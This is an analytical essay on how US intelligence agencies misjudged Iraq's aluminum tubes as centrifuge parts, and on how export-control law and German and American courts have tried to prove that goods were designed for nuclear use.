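The military's rocket engineers considered the tubes "excessively tightly toleranced" for a rocket, but perfectly usable in one. The Department of Energy thought the tolerances differed less from American practice than they appeared to, because the Army center had compared only a few measurements and left out 25 pages of other requirements for the Mark 66 rocket. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that Iraq's tolerances were tighter than usual for rockets, but that several other explanations were as likely as use in centrifuges.

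One explanation for the tight specifications was inexperience. An engineer copying someone else's product may not know which measurements matter and may specify all of them tightly to be safe. The rocket engineers and the Department of Energy both suggested this to Senate staff.

In August 2001 the Department of Energy also judged the tolerances to be two to five times looser than it would expect for a rotor. If Iraq had meant to thin the walls from 3.3 mm to about 1 mm, it would have cut away the precisely made surfaces it had paid for.

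Albright goes further and calls the CIA's later emphasis on tightening tolerances contrived, because the agency had already decided that the first, less precise tubes were for centrifuges. That seems a little unfair, since the Senate Intelligence Committee quotes a July 2001 CIA assessment that already mentioned tight tolerances, so the agency did not invent the argument afterwards. Still, later orders with tighter tolerances could hardly explain a conclusion the agency reached in April 2001.

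Iraq asked for anodized tubes, which have a protective coating. Department of Energy analysts pointed out that aluminum already resists the uranium gas in a centrifuge, and Zippe told them he had not anodized his rotors. CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency analysts accepted that a rotor did not need the coating but thought Iraqi officials might believe it did. They based this on a human source's report, distributed in November 2002. The Department of Energy said the report conflicted with what the same source had told investigators after the Gulf War.

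Anodizing is common on military equipment kept outdoors. Iraq had lost thousands of older, uncoated tubes to corrosion, and it told the IAEA it wanted to protect the new ones. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, traced the careful packing to the same problem. An academic in Baghdad had found that bare tubes corroded when stacked against each other outside, and he recommended keeping them apart.

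### Price, quantity and secrecy

The agencies that judged the tubes to be for centrifuges thought that Iraq was paying a high price, up to $17.50 a tube, and that this showed a project of national importance. An analyst at the Department of Energy asked an American manufacturer for a quote on similar tubes without the tight tolerances, and the manufacturer quoted $19.27 a tube. Most intelligence reports put Iraq's price lower still, at $15 or $16, so the price was not evidence for either use.

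Analysts drew opposite conclusions from the number of tubes Iraq tried to buy. The CIA thought an order for 60,000 fitted mass production of centrifuges. The Department of Energy thought it was far too many, since 10,000 to 20,000 would have been enough to enrich uranium for two bombs a year, and Iraq would have needed well over a decade to build 60,000 centrifuges. The CIA replied that Iraq habitually bought more than it needed and would expect to reject many tubes.

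The Army's analysts thought 60,000 tubes were too few for rockets, because an army at war could fire that many in less than a week. They did not know that Iraq had bought 160,000 tubes in the 1980s, and they had no estimate of how many rockets it was making. Iraq was making about 50 a day, or 10,000 a year, so the order would have lasted roughly six years. That is a long time, but not absurd for a factory struggling to find suppliers.

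The CIA cited Iraq's use of middlemen and its persistence in approaching many suppliers as signs of secrecy. But the arms embargo gave Iraq a reason to hide purchases of rocket parts too. CIA analysts who followed Iraqi trade told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iraq even used front companies for everyday goods it could have bought legally. The Department of Energy thought haggling with several suppliers at once looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one. Albright adds that a later trader used a code name but faxed the tubes' exact specifications to foreign companies.

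The agencies also cited Saddam Hussein's personal interest in the purchase, based on a single report from a foreign intelligence service in August 2002. According to the commission's *Case Study*, two CIA officers who attended the relevant meeting remembered the foreign officer's words differently. Even if the report was right, Saddam might have taken an interest in the next shipment whatever the tubes were for, because Iraq had already lost one by then.

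The best circumstantial evidence against a centrifuge programme was that nobody found the other parts. Besides a rotor, each centrifuge would have needed two end caps, two bearings and a casing, but the Senate Intelligence Committee received no reports of Iraq trying to buy these in anything like the required numbers. The CIA generally explained such gaps by saying that Iraq was good at hiding things. But Western intelligence had found the tube order fairly easily, and it is hard to see why Iraq would have hidden the bearings so much better than the tubes.

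### September and October 2002

The public heard the centrifuge explanation before the agencies had formally debated it. On September 8, 2002, *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Iraq had sought the tubes for centrifuges. The same day, Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said on CNN that the tubes were "really only suited" for nuclear weapons programmes, and Vice President Dick Cheney also linked them to enrichment. Four days later, President George W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that Iraq had tried to buy tubes "used to enrich uranium for a nuclear weapon".

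Rice's claim went beyond what the CIA had written. In June 2001 the agency had accepted that the tubes could serve as rocket bodies, though it considered this less likely. On September 13, 2002, a second *Times* article mentioned the disagreement but quoted an official who said the best experts, at laboratories like Oak Ridge, supported the CIA. Officials at the Department of Energy, which owns Oak Ridge, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the vast majority of its scientists did not support the agency's view. The CIA's director, George Tenet, testified that he had not known about the debate until mid-September, about 17 months after it began.

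Members of the committee had asked for the National Intelligence Estimate, and the agencies had only a few weeks to write it. To save time, the official in charge took the section on the tubes from a CIA paper written that September. Analysts met on September 25 to review the draft. The Army's rocket analysts did not attend, so the Defense Intelligence Agency represented them.

In the final text, most agencies judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The document included long dissents about the tubes from the Department of Energy and the State Department's bureau. Only the State Department's bureau also dissented from the conclusion about the programme. It wrote that Iraq might be pursuing nuclear weapons in an organised way, but that the evidence was inadequate to conclude that it was.

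The Department of Energy understood the tubes best, and it rejected them as evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Although they were the main evidence, the department still concluded, wrongly, that the programme had restarted, because of Iraq's other purchases and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. The commission considered this argument flawed. One of the department's analysts admitted to the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and deny the restart, so technical reasons may not fully explain the mistake.

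Sources disagree about whether politics influenced the other agencies. The commission's *Case Study* reports that analysts universally denied changing their judgments under pressure, and it attributes the error to poor analysis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says the sharp change between earlier assessments and the estimate suggests undue influence but does not prove it. The CIA had concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges by April 2001, well before the public campaign for war, so that campaign cannot explain the original mistake. It may help explain why the dissents got so little attention afterwards. According to the Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*, administration officials played them down in public.

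Secretary of State Colin Powell mentioned the disagreement in his address to the Security Council on February 5, 2003, but said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges. Most agencies in the estimate did think so, but most people who knew about centrifuges probably did not. Powell relied heavily on the tubes' tolerances, asking why Iraq would keep refining something that would soon be "blown into shrapnel".

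### What inspectors found in Iraq

By then, the IAEA was getting an answer to Powell's question. Its inspectors had returned to Iraq in late 2002 and could visit the rocket factory, where workers were making propellant and warheads and painting finished rockets. Iraq had about 13,000 rockets in stock made from the older tubes. It told inspectors that its remaining usable tubes would run out in 12 to 18 months, which explained why it wanted more.

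Inspectors also interviewed the engineer responsible for the tolerances. He had orders to improve the rocket without redesigning it, and the tubes were one of the few things he could change because Iraq already had the other parts. Every change needed approval up to the minister. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the IAEA found in the paperwork that each request for tighter tolerances had led to a matching request to suppliers.

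This evidence was much better than anything the agencies had learned from the tubes themselves, because it showed who had wanted the precision and when, and connected the orders to an existing product. The IAEA also brought in centrifuge specialists from the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain. They judged it highly unlikely that Iraq could have carried out the redesign needed to use the tubes as rotors.

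Mohamed ElBaradei reported the agency's findings to the Security Council on March 7, less than two weeks before the invasion. IAEA officials told Senate staff that they could not entirely rule out centrifuge use, but that the rocket explanation fit all the evidence while the centrifuge explanation had many inconsistencies. The CIA and the Army center did not change their assessments.

After the war, the Iraq Survey Group could read captured documents and question officials who no longer had to fear Saddam Hussein. In 2004 it concluded that the rocket programme best explained the tubes. It found no sign that anyone in Iraq had tried to design a centrifuge with an 81 mm aluminum rotor. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme before 1991, said he would have hesitated "a million times" before trying to change the size of the design he knew.

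The group also linked the tubes' precision to a 17-person committee that Iraq set up in 2000 to improve the rocket's poor accuracy. Older drawings let the outside diameter vary across a range of 0.4 mm, which the committee cut to 0.1 mm. It also limited variation in each tube's weight to 30 grams either way, down from 150 in the 1997 drawing, because rockets of more equal weight were expected to land closer together.

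### Facts that did not fit neatly

The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq accepted less precise tubes for its rockets, which suggests the rockets did not need the precision it had required of imports. In 2002, after failing to import tubes, Iraq began making its own. Their outside diameter could vary across 0.3 mm, three times the range allowed for imports. The engineer in charge of production told his superiors that these tubes would work just as well. Rockets made from them passed flight tests at the end of 2002, and the army approved the looser specification in January 2003.

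At about the same time, the same engineer gave a company in Syria the old, tight specification. Iraq was still negotiating with that company when the war began, although it knew the tubes had become an international issue. Iraq had also looked into making the rocket bodies from steel, which suggests aluminum might not have been essential. In March 2003, it told the IAEA, incorrectly, that its pre-1991 tubes had met the tighter standard.

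The head of the committee told investigators that many engineers wanted to drop the rocket in favour of a 107 mm one that was easier to make and had a larger warhead. A sceptical analyst could reasonably ask why Iraq was going to such trouble over the original rocket.

The group attributed the tight specifications mostly to bureaucracy. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who ran Iraq's arms production, demanded quick results and had a frightening temper. According to people in the programme, the committee tightened some specifications mainly to look effective. The production engineer also feared that he would have to pay for faulty tubes, and officials who could not pay such debts might go to prison, so he protected himself by asking suppliers for twice the precision he needed. Iraq probably used the old figures in the new Syrian negotiations because the army had only just approved the looser ones.

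This explanation is convenient, since fear of an angry boss could account for almost any strange specification. It is more believable because the group had technical drawings and quality-control records as well as interviews, which alone would be weak evidence. Huwaysh, for example, claimed he had ordered a change of alloy after the 2001 seizure, but the official who supposedly received the order denied it.

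A foreign intelligence service reported that somebody had asked a supplier about tubes 84 mm across. If true, this would have been more serious, because tubes that wide would not have fitted the rocket's launcher. The group could not connect the inquiry to Iraq, and noted that Iraq already owned 500 tons of solid aluminum shafts 120 mm across, from which it could have made larger tubes if it had wanted them for centrifuges.

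The Iraq Survey Group did find that Saddam Hussein still hoped to acquire a nuclear capability eventually. According to the summary of its findings, he wanted to rebuild Iraq's weapons programmes once sanctions ended and the economy recovered. It was therefore reasonable for the CIA to suspect him of nuclear ambitions, but he could have had those ambitions and still ordered the tubes for rockets.

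### "Could be used" and "intended for"

According to the commission's *Case Study*, the analysts' central mistake was to treat their finding that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges as support for the view that it meant to. The CIA told policymakers that agencies disagreed about the tubes' most likely use, but stressed that all of them agreed the tubes could be used in centrifuges. Because of that agreement, many analysts at the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency saw the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme.

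The mistake is easier to see as a matter of odds. By the usual rule for updating on evidence:

odds of centrifuges over rockets after seeing the order = odds before × (chance that a centrifuge programme would order these tubes ÷ chance that a rocket programme would)

Showing that the tubes could work in a centrifuge proves only that there is some chance a centrifuge programme would have chosen them. The conclusion depends on how that chance compares with the chance that a rocket programme would have chosen them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a centrifuge programme would have picked exactly these tubes one time in 100, and a programme to make this particular rocket one time in two. An analyst who began by thinking centrifuges ten times likelier than rockets should then conclude that rockets are five times likelier.

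The CIA's initial suspicion was understandable. In November 1990 the agencies had expected that Iraq would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer, and they did not want to underestimate it again. Because its suspicion was strong, the CIA should have looked for evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations for the tubes, but it put considerable effort into evidence that could not.

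The CIA paid for tests to see whether the tubes could survive spinning at centrifuge speeds. The estimate cited a run at 60,000 revolutions per minute. In January 2003 the CIA reported success at 90,000, then had to correct the report. Of 31 tests, only one had reached that speed without visible damage to the tube, and it had lasted 65 minutes rather than two hours. The Department of Energy replied that a rotor has to run for years, and that some tubes had failed only slightly above 90,000. The argument became bitter, even though the tests could not show whether the tubes were meant for centrifuges or rockets. Every agency had already accepted that properly made tubes of this alloy could work as rotors.

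The CIA's analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agency had not involved the Department of Energy because "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

Iraq's pressure tests on the tubes were more informative. The agencies argued in the estimate that the tests produced stresses like those in a spinning rotor. The Department of Energy pointed out that manufacturers routinely pressure-test rocket motor cases, which have to contain burning fuel, and do not normally test rotors that way. The stresses might be similar, but Iraq was much more likely to choose a pressure test if it was making rockets.

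The CIA also held the two explanations to different standards. It considered the tubes suitable for centrifuges even though someone would have to cut them, thin the walls and design a machine around them. But it rejected rockets because the tubes were more precise than a rocket needed, even though they fitted one exactly. If it had allowed for adaptation in both cases, or demanded a close fit in both, rockets would have been the better explanation.

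If the tubes were for centrifuges, the one serious explanation for the exact match was that Iraq had copied the rocket's dimensions to disguise the order. The CIA and the Army center both adopted a version of this idea and called Iraq's rocket explanation a cover story. This was possible, since Iraq had deceived inspectors before. But under this theory, evidence for rockets no longer counted against centrifuges, and the commission complained that the theory had become almost impossible to disprove.

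Rockets would also have been a poor cover story for a nuclear programme, because importing rocket parts was illegal too. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who led Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, told investigators that pretending to buy rocket parts would not have helped much, since Iraq had trouble importing anything. He had an obvious interest in denying a nuclear programme, but he was right about the sanctions.

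### Whether better procedure would have helped

Better procedure would probably have led most agencies to the right answer about the tubes. The commission considered the question largely technical and the important facts "known or knowable" before the war. The Department of Energy had identified the rocket by May 2001 from inspectors' records, without a spy in Baghdad or access to the factory.

The agencies often did not see each other's work on the tubes. The CIA sent many of its papers only to senior policymakers, so analysts elsewhere could not check them. The Army's analyst on Iraq had not read anything by the Department of Energy and knew its position only from the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which both disagreed with it. The CIA then cited the Army's view as expert support, although that view was not fully independent of the CIA's.

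An outside review could have caught this, but the CIA's was hardly an outside review. A passage reprinted by National Review, apparently from Tenet's memoir, describes a "red team" of experts assembled to test the centrifuge theory. This was presumably the group of contractors that the Senate Intelligence Committee examined. The contractors received a stack of material from the CIA on September 16, 2002, spoke to no other agency about it, and delivered a report supporting the CIA the next day.

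The simplest missing step was getting the specifications of the Italian rocket. The commission found that a CIA officer had suggested this and that the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already decided the tubes were for centrifuges. But the CIA's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had asked the foreign government twice and received nothing. Either way, neither the CIA nor the Defense Intelligence Agency had the specifications until well after the invasion began.

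Albright also objects to the estimate's method. About ten agencies each had one vote, so agencies without centrifuge experts could outvote those with them. He would have sent the question to a standing committee of nuclear specialists that already advised the director. That seems sensible, though centrifuge specialists might not have known about Italian rockets either. The review needed experts in both centrifuges and rockets, and someone to make them examine the same evidence.

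Before the war, such a review could have concluded that the tubes were much more likely to be for rockets, and perhaps explained what would change that judgment. It could not have ruled out that they were for both rockets and centrifuges. Albright, though critical of the CIA, accepts that someone could legitimately have argued this before inspectors returned. Iraq might have ordered 60,000 tubes for its rocket factory and diverted some to centrifuges, and the diverted tubes would have been identical to the rest.

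The exact match made rockets the better guess in 2001, but the physical evidence did not fully settle Iraq's purpose. To be more certain, inspectors needed to see the production line and read the engineers' requests to their minister, and they could do neither from outside Iraq.

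## How have courts and regulators tried to make design purpose provable?

The inspectors who explained the purpose of Iraq's tubes could visit the factory and read its engineers' paperwork. A licensing officer usually sees only an application, and a court sees only what investigators managed to find. American regulators have written a detailed definition of "specially designed" that sets out which facts and documents count. German courts have had less guidance and have inferred purpose from drawings, prices and telephone calls. In most of the criminal cases, evidence about the buyer and the seller seems to have mattered more than evidence about the goods.

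### The American definition

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains a control list that covers dual-use goods and some military ones, and many of its entries are for "specially designed" items. According to BIS's *Specially Designed FAQs* (2014), a single definition has applied to all of these entries since October 15, 2013. The State Department uses a nearly identical definition for its munitions list, published in the online federal code (eCFR, *Specially designed*).

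The definition has two steps, known as "catch and release". The first step catches an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the list entry. BIS gives the example of a garage-door opener. One entry covers electrical equipment specially designed to set off explosives. Somebody could do that with the opener's coded signal, but the opener is not caught, because its short range and simple coding are only what a garage door needs. A device with a longer range, protection against interference and signals specific to blasting caps would be caught, because those properties make it good at setting off explosives.

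So an item doesn't meet the standard just because it could serve the controlled purpose, though CIA analysts reasoned roughly that way about Iraq's tubes. In missile-related entries, the American regulations use "usable in" and "capable of" for that weaker test, which covers equipment that suits a purpose even if nobody configured it for that purpose. BIS gives the example of any military-grade memory circuit, which would work in a missile's guidance system.

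"Peculiarly responsible" is still hard to apply. The law firm Steptoe calls the language "highly vague" because an exporter may need to know the whole market for related products to tell which properties are special. It adds that the answer could change as technical standards change. Something similar happened with nuclear-grade graphite, whose purity stopped being unusual.

This first test is the entire definition for complete products and materials. Parts, accessories and software face a second, much broader test, which catches anything made for use in or with a listed item. Applied alone, it would catch every screw in a military aircraft, so BIS added a second step with six exemptions, and a part needs to meet only one. In the table, "lightly controlled" means listed only for anti-terrorism reasons.

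| Release | What takes the part out of control | Records from development needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government has already classified it under an entry that does not use the term, or as unlisted | No |
| 2 | It is a screw, washer, spring, wire or other minor part that the rule names | No |
| 3 | It is equivalent to a part in production that an unlisted or lightly controlled product uses | No |
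| 4 | Its maker developed it for both controlled products and unlisted or lightly controlled ones | Yes |
| 5 | Its maker developed it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind | Yes |
| 6 | Its maker developed it for unlisted products, or for a mix of unlisted and lightly controlled ones | Yes |

The last three releases depend on what the designer intended, and BIS accepts them only if documents from the time of development support them. Such documents can include early design information, marketing plans, declarations in patent applications and contracts. An exporter without them cannot use these releases, even if its claim about the designer's intent is true.

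That puts the burden of proof on the exporter. A company that bought an old design without its files can't use these releases, and a factory is not exempt just because it doesn't know what its customer wants. The Chinese plant that made Iraq's tubes apparently did not know what they were for, but under the American rule it would have needed documents showing that it had developed them as a general-purpose product.

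BIS states that, under the third release, a part's original purpose no longer matters once the part is in production and an ordinary product in production, such as a pick-up truck, also uses it. A component first developed for a fighter aircraft can therefore stop being controlled even if nobody modifies it. The trigger lists have no general release like this for goods that meet the "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) standard.

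### One fuel pump, two versions

BIS explains what counts as an equivalent part with the example of an aircraft fuel pump. A manufacturer already makes the pump for a lightly controlled civil aircraft in production, and an air force wants it for a military aircraft. The Commerce entry for military aircraft parts covers any part specially designed for such an aircraft, without naming particular types, so the pump is caught at the first step.

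The exporter then finds that the first two releases do not apply, because the government has not classified the pump before and a pump is not a minor part like a screw. For the third, the exporter compares the military version with the civil one. If the manufacturer changed the shape only to fit the space available, and the pump works exactly as before, the two versions are equivalent and the pump is released.

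In the second version, the manufacturer also uses stronger materials so that the pump can work at higher pressure. This pump remains controlled because its performance is not equivalent to the civil one's. The exporter could still try the fourth release. If a marketing plan from the design stage shows that the company also meant to sell the stronger pump for civil aircraft, the pump is released, even if every one sold so far has gone to the air force. BIS treats the first use and the share of the market as irrelevant. A marketing plan written after the export problem arose would not help.

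Two companies could therefore make identical high-pressure pumps and face different controls because only one had planned for civil customers and kept a record of the plan. This follows from basing controls on purpose, which isn't a physical property of the pump, though the result may seem arbitrary. An exporter who thinks the result is unreasonable can ask for a review, and BIS can classify the part as not specially designed if the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all agree.

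### Which nuclear goods the definition covers

The definition does not apply to the equipment most closely associated with the treaty phrase. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses exports of reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and their EDP equipment under its own rules. Commerce licenses what remains, which the NRC rules call "other nuclear-related commodities".

The NRC has copied the wording of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Its lists used to say "specially designed or prepared", until NRC's *Export of Nuclear Equipment and Materials* (1996) changed "specially" to "especially" throughout to match the NSG. A 2014 update, NRC's *Export Controls and Physical Security Standards*, repeated that the lists are only illustrative. The lists have no catch and release, so an American official deciding whether a centrifuge part is EDP has entries and notes to work from, but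 no general exemption for screws and no rule about development records.

The definition is also irrelevant to many of the nuclear goods that Commerce does license. For example, one entry covers any valve that is at least 5 millimetres in nominal size, has a bellows seal, and is made of or lined with aluminum or a nickel-rich metal. The definition matters for the smaller group of entries that use the term, such as the one for generators and other equipment made for nuclear power plants.

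The European Union combines trigger-list and dual-use goods in one control list, whose nuclear section uses "specially designed or prepared". Britain kept this wording when it left the EU. Neither list has a general definition like the US Commerce Department's. Using "specially" instead of "especially" seems to make no practical difference, but the words "or prepared" might, because the Commerce definition does not include them. That definition partly makes up for the omission by treating changes to a product's basic performance as new development. Under that rule, a manufacturer that adapts an ordinary pump for a controlled use has developed a new pump, which is close to what "prepared" seems to mean in the trigger lists.

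Numerical criteria can also be wrong. The NRC's 1996 rule corrected a metric conversion error in the figures for centrifuge fibres that had brought many harmless products under control. An official could find that mistake by checking the arithmetic, but mistakes about purpose are harder to find, and in Germany they have been disputed in criminal trials.

### Centrifuge parts described as pen parts

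In 1998 a court in Stuttgart sentenced Ernest Piffl, who ran the German company Team GmbH, to three and a half years in prison for exporting centrifuge parts to Pakistan. exportcontrols.info's *Team GmbH and Ernest Piffl*, a case study by David Albright's institute, describes the trial, drawing mostly on trade press reports.

The parts were thousands of small aluminum-alloy tubes, about 200 millimetres long and less than 12 millimetres in diameter. They were unfinished scoops. A finished scoop is a bent tube that draws uranium gas out of a spinning rotor. The German control list included scoops, but Piffl's tubes were still straight, and he argued that the list did not cover unfinished parts. He also said he had not known their real use and described them as parts for writing instruments.

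An exporter might have made the first argument about Iraq's aluminum tubes too. The Stuttgart court rejected it. A note to the German list extended control to special components of listed products, defined as parts "specifically designed for these products" that could only be used in them. This definition is stricter than the EDP phrase, which allows an item to have other uses. The court reasoned that the tubes were already centrifuge components because bending and finishing them was fairly easy. That reasoning might not apply to a part that still needed difficult work.

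The evidence of purpose was unusually good. A centrifuge expert testified that the company's drawing showed an unfinished scoop, probably for the G2, a German-designed centrifuge from the 1970s. Piffl also had classified drawings of centrifuge components. They included one that a pen manufacturer would have no use for, a mid-1980s drawing of an unfinished scoop for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company.

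The price, about 20 marks per tube, was also consistent with centrifuge use. That is cheap for a centrifuge part but far more than a pen manufacturer would pay. The export permit for the last shipment, which German authorities seized in 1993, named a "Directorate of Technical Equipment" in Islamabad, but the court found that the tubes were going to A. Q. Khan's enrichment laboratory.

Piffl had been in friendly contact with officials in the Pakistani programme, including Khan, since 1973. German intelligence had tapped his calls to Pakistan, and he had also been one of its informants. The court concluded that he should have known about the nuclear use, and he eventually made a partial confession. With only the straight tubes as evidence, a court would have had a much harder decision, since thin aluminum pipes are not rare.

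### Aluminum tubes for North Korea

In April 2003, authorities stopped 214 aluminum tubes on a French freighter at the Egyptian port of Damietta. German intelligence had warned France about the shipment. Prosecutors charged Hans-Werner Truppel, head of the German company Optronic, with trying to send the tubes to North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. They also charged two employees of a Hamburg shipping firm.

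The tubes were British-made, and German authorities believed a North Korean state company had ordered them, according to a news brief by OODA Loop (2003). Prosecutors charged Truppel with breaking German export law by failing to get a government permit. The shipping papers listed the tubes as being for the Chinese aeronautics industry, which prosecutors called an implausible pretext.

Truppel's lawyers accused the authorities of entrapment, arguing that the Hamburg firm had received initial approval for the shipment and that the authorities objected only later. DW's *Trial of Nuke Tube Businessman Begins* (2003) reports that the court immediately dismissed this argument. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the German foreign ministry and German intelligence were due to testify. Truppel faced up to 15 years in prison, and the court expected to give its verdict on December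 17. These reports were published before the trial and as it opened, so they are good evidence of what prosecutors alleged but not of what the court accepted.

North Korea's aluminum tubes had a stronger technical link to centrifuges than Iraq's. Albright (2007), in *North Korea’s Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant*, examined the thousands of tubes that the country had bought or tried to buy from Germany and Russia. He had criticised the American claims about Iraq's tubes, but he found that North Korea's matched the outer casing of a P-2-type centrifuge, a more advanced model than the one Khan first built. The casing does not spin, so it can be made from a weaker and more common alloy than a rotor.

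Casings are also on the trigger list. The NRC's 1996 text describes a rigid cylinder with walls up to 30 millimetres thick, precisely machined ends and one or more flanges for mounting. A plain tube would still need that machining, which again raises Piffl's question about unfinished parts. Prosecutors might have found the question harder to answer here, since Albright describes the tubes as easy to obtain internationally. But they may not have had to answer it, because European rules already allowed governments to require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were for a nuclear weapons programme.

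Albright also warned against inferring too much from the match. In November 2002 the CIA had told Congress that North Korea was building a plant that could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year. Albright thought the CIA had relied heavily on the tubes, without evidence of large purchases of more sensitive parts. North Korea might have stored the tubes, bought them for another country or abandoned its plans.

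He concluded that a large plant probably did not exist. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges. His scepticism about the country's ambitions now looks too strong, though the visit did not show what North Korea had been building in 2002. Even tubes that fit a centrifuge exactly are weak evidence of how many centrifuges a country can finish or when it can finish them.

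### An inquiry for 100,000 magnets

In February 2013 the *Washington Post* reported that Iran had tried to buy 100,000 ring magnets from China in 2011 (Warrick 2013, *Iran's Bid to Buy Banned Magnets Stokes Fears about Major Expansion*). Warrick wrote that the magnets were made of barium strontium ferrite and that their dimensions appeared to match those of the magnets in the IR-1, Iran's basic centrifuge. China's sale of similar ring magnets to Pakistan had already caused a dispute.

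The story was based on a report by Albright's institute. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Latest Smoking Gun on Iran’s Nuclear Program Just Another Misfire* reproduces the institute's conclusion that the "large potential order" implied that Iran intended to greatly expand its number of IR-1 centrifuges. To reach that conclusion, the institute had to infer that the magnets were for centrifuges and that whoever asked about them was acting on a government plan.

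In LobeLog's *Q&A on the Iranian Nuclear Crisis with Yousaf Butt*, Butt, a physicist at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, says that the "purchase orders" reported by the *Post* did not exist and that there were no magnets, only an inquiry that someone in Iran had allegedly posted on a website. In a later article for Arms Control Law, *What is the Quality of Scientific Evidence Against Iran?* (2014), he calls the story exaggerated and inaccurate and reports that the newspaper's ombudsman eventually became involved.

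Butt was right about the purchase orders. An order commits money and usually comes with a specification and a delivery address. An inquiry costs nothing, and a trader with no customers yet may post one to find out whether becoming a supplier would be profitable.

But according to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), the inquiry was posted on a Chinese site in the name of an Iranian trading company, Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars. Canada had sanctioned the company in 2012 for supporting Iran's sensitive nuclear activities. Albright had also consulted a centrifuge expert and an unnamed European government. The company's history makes a nuclear customer more likely than it would be for a random trader, though a company that supplies a nuclear programme can also supply a loudspeaker factory.

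Judging the match in dimensions requires knowing how often ordinary buyers ask for ferrite rings of that size. If they often do, the match proves little. The figure of 100,000 is similarly ambiguous, since that many magnets could be meant for a big enrichment plant or an ordinary consumer product. It seems reasonable to suspect from this evidence that the magnets were for centrifuges, but not to infer a plan for tens of thousands of machines.

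As with Iraq's tubes, the law did not depend on the answer. Warrick reported that the magnets were on a UN list of goods Iran was barred from importing.

### Sihai Cheng's pressure gauges

American prosecutors did not have to show what the goods were designed for in their case against Sihai Cheng, a Chinese trader who sent pressure transducers to Iran. Enrichment plants use these sensitive gauges to monitor the gas in their centrifuges. MKS Instruments of Massachusetts made Cheng's gauges for general industrial sale. The NSG's dual-use list identifies such gauges by the material of their sensing parts and by their measuring range and accuracy.

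According to the Justice Department, the gauges needed an American licence to go to China and could not legally go to Iran. Cheng and his associates used fraudulently obtained Commerce licences to get them to China. In Shanghai he removed the American serial numbers and sent the gauges on to Iran. The Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran* adds that he ordered more than 1,000, worth over $1.8 million, between April 2009 and January 2011. They went to Tehran in small batches to avoid the manufacturer's attention.

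Cheng pleaded guilty in December 2015, and the court sentenced him the following month to nine years. ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods* calls this the longest American sentence ever for export violations. BIS's *Order Denying Export Privileges* describes the offence as conspiring to export the gauges to Iran without Treasury authorisation. To prove it, prosecutors needed evidence of where the goods had gone and whether Cheng knew. He had left a great deal of evidence about both, in what Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2020) describe in *Illicit Trade Networks* as an "enormously rich collection" of chats, e-mails and other documents.

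The use of the gauges became important at sentencing, where Albright appeared as the prosecution's expert witness. According to the Justice Department, Judge Patti Saris found that Cheng had "knowingly provided material support to develop a nuclear weapon". A public photograph had already shown President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad at the Natanz enrichment plant beside MKS transducers mounted on centrifuges. The photograph is strong evidence of how the gauges were used, but it would have done little to prove design purpose, since MKS had not designed them for Natanz.

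A purpose test would probably not have covered Cheng's gauges, because under the Commerce definition a manufacturer with good records could have shown that it developed them for general use. Since the entry listed measured properties instead, the court did not need to rely on the nuclear use to establish that the export was illegal, and could consider that use when sentencing him.

### Which evidence has carried weight

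Drawings have been the best evidence that somebody designed a part for a centrifuge. They can show the part in its finished position and, as in Piffl's case, at an unfinished stage. But the relevant drawing may be in another country, as with Iraq's tubes.

Matching dimensions are useful when the match is close and no ordinary product shares them. The Dutch businessman Henk Slebos sent bearing parts to Pakistan in 2001. Arms Control Wonk (2006) relays a report by the journalist Mark Hibbs, whose intelligence sources said the parts included thousands of steel balls that precisely matched an old Urenco centrifuge. Pakistan had given up that design by about 1985, so officials strongly believed the parts were for centrifuges that Khan was supplying to other countries, such as Libya and Iran. The match helped to identify the customer as well as the purpose. The Dutch court did not disclose the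 shipment of balls, so this account is the view of intelligence officials rather than a finding at trial.

Orders and correspondence have usually shown who would use the goods more clearly than what they were designed for. In one German case, four men supplied more than a thousand valves to the company responsible for designing and building Iran's Arak reactor. The customer's identity made the intended use fairly obvious, even though the valves could be used in many kinds of plant. The Wisconsin Project's *German Authorities Sentence Four Men for Supplying Iran with Valves* reports punishments ranging from probation to four years in prison.

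False statements have mattered because they suggest that the seller knew something was wrong, and because they can be offences in themselves. A Munich court sentenced a businessman, named only as Rainer V., to seven years and three months for supplying Pakistan with pumps and other enrichment equipment. Dawn reports that the charges included giving the authorities false information to obtain dual-use export approvals. But, as with Iraq's tubes, a lie about the customer doesn't show what the goods were really for. Piffl's story about pens was damaging mainly because the price and the drawings contradicted it.

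Development records have a formal role only in the American definition, where exporters use them to get a part released from controls. None of these prosecutions seems to have depended on them, as smugglers tend to be traders who buy finished goods and have no development files. The records should be more useful to an honest manufacturer that wants a clear answer before it ships.

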